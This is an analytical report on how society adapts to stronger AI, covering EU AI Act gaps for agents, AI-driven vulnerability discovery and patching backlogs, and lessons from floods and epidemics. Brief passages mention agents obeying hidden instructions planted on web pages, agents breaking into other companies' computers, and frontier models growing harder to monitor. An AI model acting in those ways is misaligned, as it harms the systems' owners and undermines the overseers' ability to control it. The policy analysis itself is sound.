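Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, found that several of the Act's requirements assume systems simpler than agents. The Act requires accuracy, which makes sense when a system's answer is right or wrong, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and the risk of fraud, with no single correct answer. The Act also requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system, but an agent that places orders and makes payments may have finished before anyone stops it, and stopping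 it doesn't cancel the orders.

Another weak point of the Act is how it divides responsibility. The company that trains a model must deal with the risk that people misuse it, but the company that turns the model into an agent has only general cybersecurity duties. The Act tells system providers to guard against attacks such as data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts a model's training material, but it doesn't specifically mention hidden instructions on a web page that an agent reads and obeys. CERRE also criticizes the Act for assuming a mostly straight line from model to system to user, when real products combine several models and services.

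Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards and guidance from the AI Office, the Commission's body for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, rather than a new Act. Standards are easier to rewrite than a statute, but these standards were already late.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. According to its preamble, the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. The regulation also softened a duty that had applied to all companies using AI since February 2025. They must now take measures to help their staff learn about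 AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

The amendments left the dates for the duties on general-purpose models unchanged, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The preamble doesn't mention the 10²⁵ threshold, which the Commission can change by itself. The AI Office now also oversees AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group and AI embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines, so it could examine a tool like Grok on X directly.

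Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and wrote that Brussels had only given itself more time. That seems right about the high-risk rules. A company that sells software for screening job applicants will have 16 more months without those duties, and its software will probably become an agent in that time. The delay could still be useful if the people writing the standards use it to work on agents, as Gardhouse and Oueslati asked, but the new dates don't require them to.

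### Can lawmakers amend fast enough?

Defenders of these laws can reply that nobody should expect a statute to anticipate every new system, and that a law that can be amended quickly is itself the adaptation. Regnier made this kind of argument about the threshold, saying that the Act provided for adjusting it over time and supplementing it with benchmarks. In practice, the time taken to amend these laws has varied.

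| What lawmakers were responding to | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI opens to the public, September 2022 | New York's companion law takes effect, November 2025 | 38 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU duties on general-purpose models start, August 2025 | 32 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU can fine model providers, August 2026 | 44 months |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | EU changes its compute threshold | Not by April 2026, 19 months later |
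| Grok's undressing feature, December 2025 | EU ban on such systems applies, December 2026 | 11 months |

Counting from a system's release is harsh on lawmakers, who can't respond to a harm before anyone knows about it. New York took just over a year to respond, counting from the first lawsuit over Setzer's death. Even so, the EU's duties on general-purpose models began five days before OpenAI released GPT-5, so lawmakers who had set out to deal with ChatGPT were regulating its successors from the start.

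The Grok case is the best evidence for the defenders. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and legislators added the nudification ban after the scandal. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament passed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The process took eight months, but a suitable bill was already before legislators when the scandal broke, and very few politicians wanted to defend the product. Even then, 11 months is longer than open-weight models now take to catch up with the best closed ones.

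The compute threshold is the more telling case, because the Act lets the Commission change it without reopening the law. From October 2025 the Commission also had a study that proposed regular reviews, but it did not make a decision. Bertuzzi described the choice as a test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability, and companies could reasonably complain if the threshold moved each time they had arranged their compliance around it. California's bot law had the opposite problem, because nobody could update it without a new bill.

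### An agency that can ask questions

Some responses needed no amendment. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

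In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Act's negotiators had not planned for agents breaking into other companies' computers, but the term "serious incident" is broad enough to cover this. The reporting duty and the people who read the reports carried over to a kind of system that didn't exist when they agreed the text.

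American courts have made less law that will last. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the Setzer case proceed and treated Character.AI's app as a product that could be defective. That reasoning would apply equally to stronger chatbots. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the point.

Broad duties only work if someone can check what providers report. According to an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget.

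## Fixing software before AI attackers exploit it

Once a programmer corrects a mistake that let intruders in, nobody can use that mistake against a computer running the corrected version, however capable their AI. Security specialists call the mistake a vulnerability, a working way to use it an exploit, and the correction a patch. A patch doesn't need continued enforcement, as a law on chatbots does, or new examples every few months, as a deepfake detector does. If adapting to weaker AI prepares people for stronger AI anywhere, it should do so in fixing software.

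To see how much fixing flaws early could help, suppose a program has 100 flaws. Today's best model can find 60, and next year's can find the same 60 and another 30.

| What defenders fix this year | Flaws next year's model can still find |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 |
| 7 of the 60 | 83 |
| All 60 | 30 |

Fixing all 60 flaws removes two-thirds of those next year's model could have found, but 30 remain, and an attacker may need only one. The middle row is closest to recent experience in open-source software, where by November 2026 maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

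### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not release the model to the public and gave defenders access first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

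Some of the flaws Mythos found were very old. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers have fixed both.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 6 October it began moving members into a wider programme that lets any qualifying security team apply to use its most capable models. Glasswing therefore ran in its original form for about six months, or about four for the members who joined in June. Anthropic was deliberately using what Toner calls an adaptation buffer, because it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6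 to 12 months of June.

In May, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many large websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic gave a few examples but no total for how many flaws the partners had fixed.

One of those examples tests fairly directly whether adaptation to weaker AI carries over to stronger AI. Mozilla searched version 148 of its Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and then version 150 with Mythos. The flaws it fixed after the first search stayed fixed, but the second search found 271 flaws, more than ten times as many as the first, and Mozilla fixed those too. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the better model may not explain the whole difference.

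### Fixing is slower than finding

Anthropic also looked for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. It keeps a public count of what happened to those it found, last updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

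| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws Anthropic knows to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that patching rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no new reports.

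These figures are rough. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but Anthropic sent about 3,200 of the 5,087 to maintainers without that check, and some of those may be false alarms. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic also found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them (*About this dashboard*, 2026), so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable.

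In June the security writer Bruce Schneier found it odd that maintainers had patched so few flaws, and he objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic partly blamed timing, since the industry's convention gives maintainers 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. That explanation has become less convincing, because even if all 629 patches by November were for flaws reported by May, maintainers would have fixed only about two in five of those flaws after more than five months.

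The main shortage is of people to fix the flaws. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they were already sorting through many worthless AI-written bug reports from other people. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model that Anthropic sells publicly. These companies have paid staff and don't have to persuade anyone else to accept their changes.

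### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on roughly 70% of websites. In 2024, researchers found several bugs in it that looked worrying, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). In 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif turned the bugs into working exploits with help from AI.

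*Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) quotes Wiz, another firm involved, as saying that proving the flaws exploitable had been "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" until AI lowered the barrier. The maintainers' 2024 decision to leave the bugs unfixed was reasonable by the usual standards, because a small team can't fix everything and starts with what attackers can use. But it depended on how skilled attackers were in 2024. Fixing the bugs then would have worked just as well against the AI of 2026.

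Calif reported its findings privately to the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language. Over several months, the foundation and its partners prepared a patch, which they planned to give to the biggest web hosts before its public release on 21 October. But Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whittaker thinks that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently.

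On the evening of 20 October, the PHP maintainers warned everyone to get ready, which told attackers where to look. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reported that governments and companies, including Nintendo, took websites offline and that dozens of agencies issued alerts. When the patch arrived the next day, many operators spent hours working out whether they used PHP and whether the update had installed.

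Greig also quotes Joviane Jardim of the security firm Detectify, who said that roughly half of all PHP websites run older versions. The PHP project no longer patches those versions. Jardim called the fix "an afternoon of updates" for anyone who knew where all their PHP was running, and thought the real danger was forgotten servers.

Attempts to exploit the flaws multiplied soon after the patch came out, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Successful attacks were much rarer. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported in late October that attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that nobody had seen mass break-ins.

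In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. Either good preparation or an exaggerated threat could explain the lack of mass break-ins. The older websites missed the patch and apparently avoided mass break-ins too. This rough comparison suggests the flaws were harder to use than people feared, and Whittaker agrees that they weren't easy. But Cloudflare and others were filtering out attack traffic before it reached many sites, patched or not. Some victims may also not know they were attacked, because a patch doesn't reveal whether somebody got in first, as Laracraft's *PHP2Shell* points out.

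The maintainers' practice of telling the largest operators first is much older than AI bug-finding, and Whittaker credits it with protecting many servers. The patch held up less well. On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another serious flaw, for which the maintainers planned no emergency patch. A month later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a flaw that reopened the original route of attack.

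Operators had also faced a similar emergency in July, when WordPress, website software that runs on PHP, rushed out fixes for flaws that attackers then exploited worldwide (Mishcon de Reya, *Critical WordPress vulnerabilities drive active global exploitation*, 2026). Operators who listed their websites in July could have used the list again in October. That is the kind of carry-over Levitt and March describe in organizations, but nobody seems to have measured it.

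### What fast patching breaks

Anthropic advises organisations to spend less time testing patches before installing them. This shortens the period in which attackers can use a known flaw, but it also leaves less time to find faults in the patch. In July 2024 a defective update to security software from CrowdStrike, later a Glasswing partner, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The update wasn't a patch for a flaw, but it reached customers as hurriedly as urgent patches do.

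Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the director of national intelligence blamed the NSA outage on work to patch flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Officials have tied only one of these outages to patching, which is too little evidence to judge how much disruption fast patching causes.

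The number of patches is also rising. Krebs reported in October that Microsoft had patched more than 1,400 flaws. A large bank can install an update on a few hundred machines, wait a day, then install it on the rest. A hospital with two technicians may have to choose between installing everything untested and falling behind, and it can't easily restart a machine that is monitoring a patient.

### Defences that don't wait for the next patch

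Anthropic's May update recommends long-established precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, because they help "without depending on any single patch landing in time". The table ranks defences by how much a more skilled attacker can undo them, from most to least.

| Defence | What a more skilled attacker can do | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one flaw | Find another flaw | That flaw stays closed |
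| Splitting a network | Break through the connections between the parts | Each barrier costs time and risks detection |
| Rewriting code in a memory-safe language | Use a different kind of mistake | One whole kind of mistake is gone |
| Making cryptography replaceable | Break the method in use | The organisation can switch to another |

**Splitting a network** limits what an intruder can reach. A hospital can keep its scanners, payroll and patient records on separate networks with a few guarded connections, so an intruder in payroll can't simply move on to the scanners. This helps whichever flaw the intruder used, and whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. Carpenter and colleagues list this kind of separation, which they call modularity, among the conditions for general resilience. However, the software that guards the connections has flaws too.

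**Memory-safe rewriting** prevents fewer kinds of flaws, but does so more reliably. In C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and of PHP's own core, programmers must keep track of which memory a program may use. If the program writes outside that memory, or keeps using memory it has given back, an attacker may be able to take over the program. A memory-safe language such as Rust enforces these rules itself. It prevents most programs that would break them from being built, and stops the rest while they are running, before they can.

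About two-thirds of the individually catalogued flaws that Anthropic had made public by November were memory errors, and so were both of October's PHP flaws. The rest included ways around login checks. One flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. Memory safety alone wouldn't have prevented the login flaws or the wolfSSL flaw.

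Google has the best evidence that this works. In 2024 it reported that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24%, after it wrote most new code in memory-safe languages. It left most of the old code alone, reasoning that people gradually find and fix the mistakes in code that stops changing. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and the PHP bugs weaken that reasoning, because old code may still contain mistakes that are too hard for people to find or use but not for AI. Rewriting old code is expensive and can introduce new mistakes. But Anthropic lists it among the tasks Mythos-class models can help with, so stronger AI may make this defence cheaper.

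### Replacing cryptography before it breaks

The encryption that protects web connections and software updates relies on mathematical problems too hard for today's computers. A large enough quantum computer could solve the most widely used ones. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, though nobody was known to have built such a computer. Two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

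On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth gives a much faster quantum method for solving certain lattice problems. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the method doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The group expects the method to improve, but still advises organisations to continue moving to the new standards. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

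That week US officials also urged a faster move because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

Organisations that had begun the move because of quantum computers were therefore better prepared when the warning came from somewhere else. Most of the work is finding every place where an organisation uses encryption and making the method replaceable, which remains useful even if the first replacement fails. In 2022, for example, researchers broke SIKE, a candidate replacement that had survived several rounds of NIST's competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST has since chosen backups that rely on different mathematics.

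This defence requires a warning and a sound alternative, and it can't protect data that has already been copied. If someone copied a company's encrypted messages in 2020 and can break the old encryption method in 2030, switching methods in between won't keep those messages secret. Some equipment, such as a satellite or an old industrial controller, may have no way to switch.

### Whether the flaws run out

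How much patching helps in the long run depends on how many flaws there are. Schneier framed this in 2014 as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each fix removes a good part of what attackers could use, and enough fixes leave them with little, but if they are dense, attackers who lose one flaw can switch to another.

Defenders have advantages if flaws are sparse. They can search their own code before releasing it, and one patch can protect every user who installs it. Anthropic hopes this will give defenders a lasting advantage. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, is more cautious. It notes that new models abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and calls for tools that favour defenders and speed up patching. It also made societal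 resilience a separate research priority in 2026, because preventing harm had not been enough on its own.

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether flaws are dense. The jump from fewer than 30 flaws to 271 in Firefox suggests they are, but it may have been a one-off clearance of mistakes that had built up over many years. Mozilla could help answer this by searching the browser with each new model and publishing the counts. Falling counts at the same level of effort would suggest that the flaws are running out, though new code keeps adding more.

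Even then, software with people to maintain it would benefit first. Reports of bugs in PHP are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, according to Whittaker, and the language's biggest corporate users pay little towards its upkeep. A perfect search for bugs in the newest version would not help the half of PHP websites on older versions until somebody upgraded them.

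## What smaller floods and epidemics did for larger ones

Mozilla's two searches of Firefox come close to a direct test of carry-over, but they are only one pair of events, a few months apart. Rivers flood the same towns repeatedly, and sometimes a later flood is much bigger than the one that led the town to prepare. Epidemics also vary in severity, so researchers have data on whether smaller disasters prepare people for larger ones.

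### Forty-five pairs of floods and droughts

Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022), in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, collected 45 cases in which two floods or two droughts struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. They scored how several things had changed by the later event, from a large decrease (−2) to a large increase (+2):

- **Hazard:** how severe the flood or drought itself was.
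- **Exposure:** how many people and how much property were in its way.
- **Vulnerability:** how easily it could harm them, given their awareness, preparation and emergency services.
- **Impact:** the harm it did, including deaths, financial losses and disruption.

Vulnerability fell in 80% of the pairs of events, and authorities managed the risk better in 71%. According to the paper's counts, whether the harm also fell depended heavily on how severe the later event was.

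| Later event, compared with the earlier one | Pairs | More harm | No change | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much more severe | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Somewhat more severe | 11 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Equally or less severe | 27 | 2 | 7 | 18 |

Six of the 11 communities whose later event was only somewhat more severe came through it no worse than before, compared with one of the seven whose later event was much more severe. This gives some support to the argument for releasing AI gradually.

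Kreibich and colleagues' main explanation is that large defences are designed to withstand events up to a certain size and stop working beyond it. The Swedish city of Malmö coped with a storm of a kind expected there about once in 24 years, which caused about €6 million of damage. A few years later, in 2014, a storm of a kind expected about once in 135 years overwhelmed the sewers, flooded basements across the city and caused about €66 million of damage.

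Cape Town had a two-year drought in 2003 and 2004. It then added a dam, and its authorities planned water restrictions, higher tariffs and a publicity campaign. The next drought began in 2015, lasted four years and reduced the city's reserves to almost nothing.

They also blame the way people judge risk. Authorities usually act only after a disaster, and people expect the kind of event they have lived through, so a town that has just had a two-metre flood tends to prepare for another two-metre flood.

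The study is limited because it compares each event with the previous one, not with what would have happened without the new defences. Cape Town's dam may have delayed the crisis by months, but the pair of events still counts as a failure. The scores also depend on judgement, although several researchers checked each one. The results are good evidence that adapting to a smaller event rarely keeps harm down in a much larger one, but they don't show that the adaptation was useless.

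### Barcelona and the Danube

In two pairs of floods, the later one was more severe but did less harm. A 2002 flood on the Danube and its tributaries cost Germany and Austria €4 billion. In 2013 the peak flow at one gauge was 31% higher, but the damage fell to €2.32 billion. Barcelona's losses fell from €33.6 million in a 1995 storm to €3.5 million in 2018.

Kreibich and colleagues found that the two places had made similar changes. Both improved their forecasts and reorganised their warning and emergency services so that different levels of government worked together. They also spent heavily, around €3.6 billion on flood management on the Danube and about €136 million on structures in Barcelona. In Germany, more people received the warnings, and they responded more effectively.

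A flood warning still helps when the water rises above the levee, because people who know six hours ahead can move their elderly relatives and their cars. That may be why combining warnings with structures worked better than structures alone, though two cases are too few to establish this.

Barcelona is the weaker example. The 2018 storm dropped more rain than the 1995 one, 45 mm against 38 mm, but over 21 hours instead of four. Its average intensity was less than a quarter of the earlier storm's, and sewers cope much better with slow rain. Neither place faced an event in the "much more severe" category. Kreibich and colleagues think the same measures might work in such events if authorities adopt them in advance, but their data include no case in which they did.

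### The levee effect

Protection can also lead people to put more at risk. When a levee keeps out ordinary floods, the land behind it looks safe, so people build there, and the rare flood that overtops the levee destroys more. Researchers call this the levee effect.

Suppose a river floods 100 houses once every ten years, an average of ten houses a year. If the town builds a levee that only a once-in-a-century flood can overtop, the average falls to one. If the town then grows to 1,000 houses behind the levee, the average returns to ten, but all 1,000 houses flood at once.

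Since the 1960s, the Jamuna River in Bangladesh has had a levee on only one bank, and the authorities have reliably maintained only parts of it. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* compares two urban and two rural areas there with different levels of protection. The better-protected areas had faster population growth and higher death rates in the 2017 floods. Complacency behind the levee is one plausible reason, but with only four areas and one flood, other local differences could also explain the death rates.

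Flood maps may have a similar effect. In the United States, regulators mark the land that has at least a 1% chance of flooding in any year. According to *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, about 24% of developed land lies within 250 metres outside that boundary, where the rules are looser but flooding is still possible. People have always built near rivers, so the clustering alone doesn't prove that the boundary caused it.

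Two large dams stood upstream of the Libyan city of Derna from the 1970s. They stopped ordinary floods, and people settled along the river channel and its floodplain, presumably because it seemed safe. On 10 and 11 September 2023, an extreme flood destroyed both dams and hit the city. *Anatomy of a foreseeable disaster* reports more than 5,000 casualties, with thousands more missing.

The same thing could happen with AI defences. A hospital that trusts its patching programme might connect scanners and drug pumps that it would once have kept off the network. Each patch would still work, but a break-in would do more damage.

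### What MERS changed in South Korea

In 2015 a traveller brought MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, back to South Korea from the Middle East. It spread mainly through hospitals, with 186 confirmed cases and 38 deaths, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. The country was not legally prepared, because its official list of infectious diseases did not yet include MERS. *Infectious disease-related laws* describes how the health ministry added it.

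Testing was slow too. At first only the national disease agency ran tests. It brought in commercial laboratories and hospitals in early June, when the number of new patients was already falling. No test had regulatory approval, so the laboratories and hospitals had to use products sold only for research, and only after officials had worked out which ones were accurate.

The government made several changes afterwards:

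- Regulators gained the power to approve a test temporarily in an emergency.
- The disease agency set up a standing group with private experts.
- A new emergency centre began monitoring outbreaks around the clock and running simulations, as *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management* explains.
- Parliament added a duty to disclose information to the public during an epidemic, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*.

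South Korea first used the emergency approvals in 2016, for the Zika virus, and took about 60 days to get private laboratories testing. For Covid-19 it took 10 days (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025, *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*).

The agency decided to bring in private laboratories when the country had only four known patients. It invited applications from test makers on 28 January 2020 and published its own method the next day. Regulators approved the first product on 4 February, and by 7 February 47 medical institutions had passed proficiency checks and begun testing. National capacity rose from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day. Less than two weeks later, officials had to test about 9,000 members of a church in Daegu after an outbreak there.

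This is the clearest measurement of carry-over in the cases so far. At the aircraft factories' learning rate, a second attempt would have taken 48 days. A MERS test cannot detect Covid-19, so the country needed a new one, but it kept the approval route, the training scheme and the relationships with private laboratories.

There are reasons to discount the figure a little. Park and colleagues work for the agency whose performance they describe. Officials probably felt more urgency about a respiratory virus spreading next door in China than about Zika, which mosquitoes usually carry. Both tests also used the same laboratory technique, and Park and colleagues say that a test for a completely new kind of pathogen might take longer. Besides the changes in law, people who remembered MERS were more willing to follow health advice, and many already wore masks against dust and pollution.

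The reforms after MERS also had a gap. According to *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*, they concentrated on hospitals. They helped the early response to Covid-19, but the government needed new law on social distancing, support for vulnerable people and the protection of human rights. MERS kills about a third of known patients but spreads poorly outside hospitals, whereas Covid-19 killed roughly 1% of those infected and spread widely outside them. A new AI system may likewise be much better than the last at one task and no better at another.

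Vietnam, which had dealt with the SARS coronavirus in 2003, contained Covid-19 well at first. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, writes that Vietnam's daily cases mostly stayed in single digits until April 2021. Then the more contagious delta variant arrived, and the measures that had worked against earlier forms of the virus failed. By September the country had more than 13,000 cases a day despite one of the world's strictest lockdowns.

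### The UK prepared for influenza

"The UK prepared for the wrong pandemic," the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry said in the *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024). Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024) shows how heavily the country's plans relied on one scenario. In 2019 the government's worst case for an influenza pandemic was 820,000 deaths. For any other new infectious disease it was 200, a figure based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. Covid-19's death toll fell between the two, and the UK had no plan for a new disease on that scale.

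Officials thought they could adapt the 2011 influenza strategy to other respiratory diseases. A witness described the idea as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The government dropped the strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that choosing the wrong virus was a smaller error than assuming a pandemic virus would spread whatever anyone did. He said that assumption led the strategy to plan for coping with deaths instead of preventing them. Hancock had an interest in blaming a document he had inherited and left in place for 18 months. But the strategy supports his point. It aimed to cope with up to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks and didn't consider suppressing the virus.

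The UK had also had smaller warnings. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was so mild, with 457 official deaths in the country, that it hid the weaknesses of the plans. Hallett concludes that it lulled governments into "a false sense of security". After the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, England opened specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with eight beds in all. These were a sensible defence against a handful of patients. The public health agency considered a few hundred cases of such diseases "large scale".

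Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) describes a rehearsal for a MERS outbreak, held in February 2016 after England's chief medical officer had raised concerns about a large outbreak. The participants discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people and agreed on 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up and a briefing on the Korean experience. Nobody took responsibility for the actions or wrote the briefing. In 2020 the UK had to build mass testing and contact tracing from scratch.

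British officials therefore knew much of what South Korea had learned. One difference is that South Korea had lost 38 people and billions of dollars in tourism, while Britain had only held a meeting. Comparing two countries can't isolate the cause, but swine flu and MERS together suggest that societies learn most from a small disaster when it does enough damage to expose what doesn't work. The same may be true of AI incidents.

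Hallett accepts that nobody could reasonably expect a country to be fully ready for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19. Her remedy resembles general resilience. She wants planners to consider many scenarios, and several of her expert witnesses favoured flexible capabilities, such as testing that can expand quickly, over a separate plan for each disease.

### Did preparedness scores predict anything?

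If general preparedness helps, better-prepared countries should have done better against COVID-19. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on measures including their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and the UK second with 77.9, but both went on to have severe outbreaks.

In an early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between these preparedness scores and how fast countries detected Covid-19 or how many people died. Other early studies found that countries rated as better prepared had higher death rates. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle*, most tests published by 2022 found that the index failed.

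Goldschmidt thought researchers had judged too early, because the virus reached countries at different times. He followed 20 European countries and measured the correlation between their preparedness scores and their Covid-19 death rates. The correlation would be +1 if death rates rose with preparedness in a perfectly straight line, and −1 if they fell in one.

| Date | Correlation between score and death rate |
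|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. In July 2021, national income per person predicted excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) about as well as the index did. Rich countries tend to have good hospitals and high scores, so the index may mostly have measured wealth.

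Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested this with data from 59 countries over five years. Countries with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Among advanced economies alone, and among emerging economies alone, the relationship was weaker and in most years no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the index is a better measure of a country's general capacity than of how it will do against similar countries.

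Splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real effect harder to detect, so this doesn't prove that preparedness is worthless. Jang and colleagues did find that higher scores on two parts of the index, early detection and the wider social and political environment, were associated with lower mortality. But they used the 2021 edition, so even those scores don't strictly predate the pandemic.

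The deeper problem, according to Goldschmidt, is that any such score would also have to forecast what governments will do. Britain's 2011 strategy added to the country's reputation for readiness, but ministers abandoned it the first time it was tested. Scores of a country's readiness for stronger AI are likely to have the same weakness if they count plans, agencies and budgets without testing them.

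### Where the comparison breaks down

Floods don't adapt to defences, but criminals who meet a new security check look for a way round it. Epidemics are somewhere in between, since viruses evolve but nobody is directing them. This should make AI harder to adapt to than the paired events suggest, at least where people use it to attack.

Engineers also know roughly how often floods of each size occur, because they have decades of river records. They can build a levee for the once-in-a-century flood and tell the town what risk remains. Their estimates are less reliable in dry regions such as Derna's, where the rare extremes are far larger than ordinary floods would suggest. For AI, there is no record from which to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century incident, so an institution deciding how severe an incident to prepare for is mostly guessing.

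Time is another difference. Germany and Austria had 11 years between their two floods to spend €3.6 billion. South Korea had nearly five years between MERS and Covid-19, and practised on Zika during one of those years. A school or a software maintainer may meet several stronger AI models in a year, which leaves much less time to prepare for each one.

Adapting to AI has some advantages over adapting to floods. Companies choose when to release a model and how big a step it is from the last one, and the paired events suggest that smaller steps are safer. AI can also help defenders, as Mythos helped Mozilla.

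How much that help speeds up an adaptation depends on which part of the work is slow. South Korea already had a working test method when its ten days began. It spent those days evaluating manufacturers' products and checking that laboratory staff could use them accurately, so an AI system that designed tests in minutes would have saved little time.

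## Oversight of AI agents after the incidents of 2026

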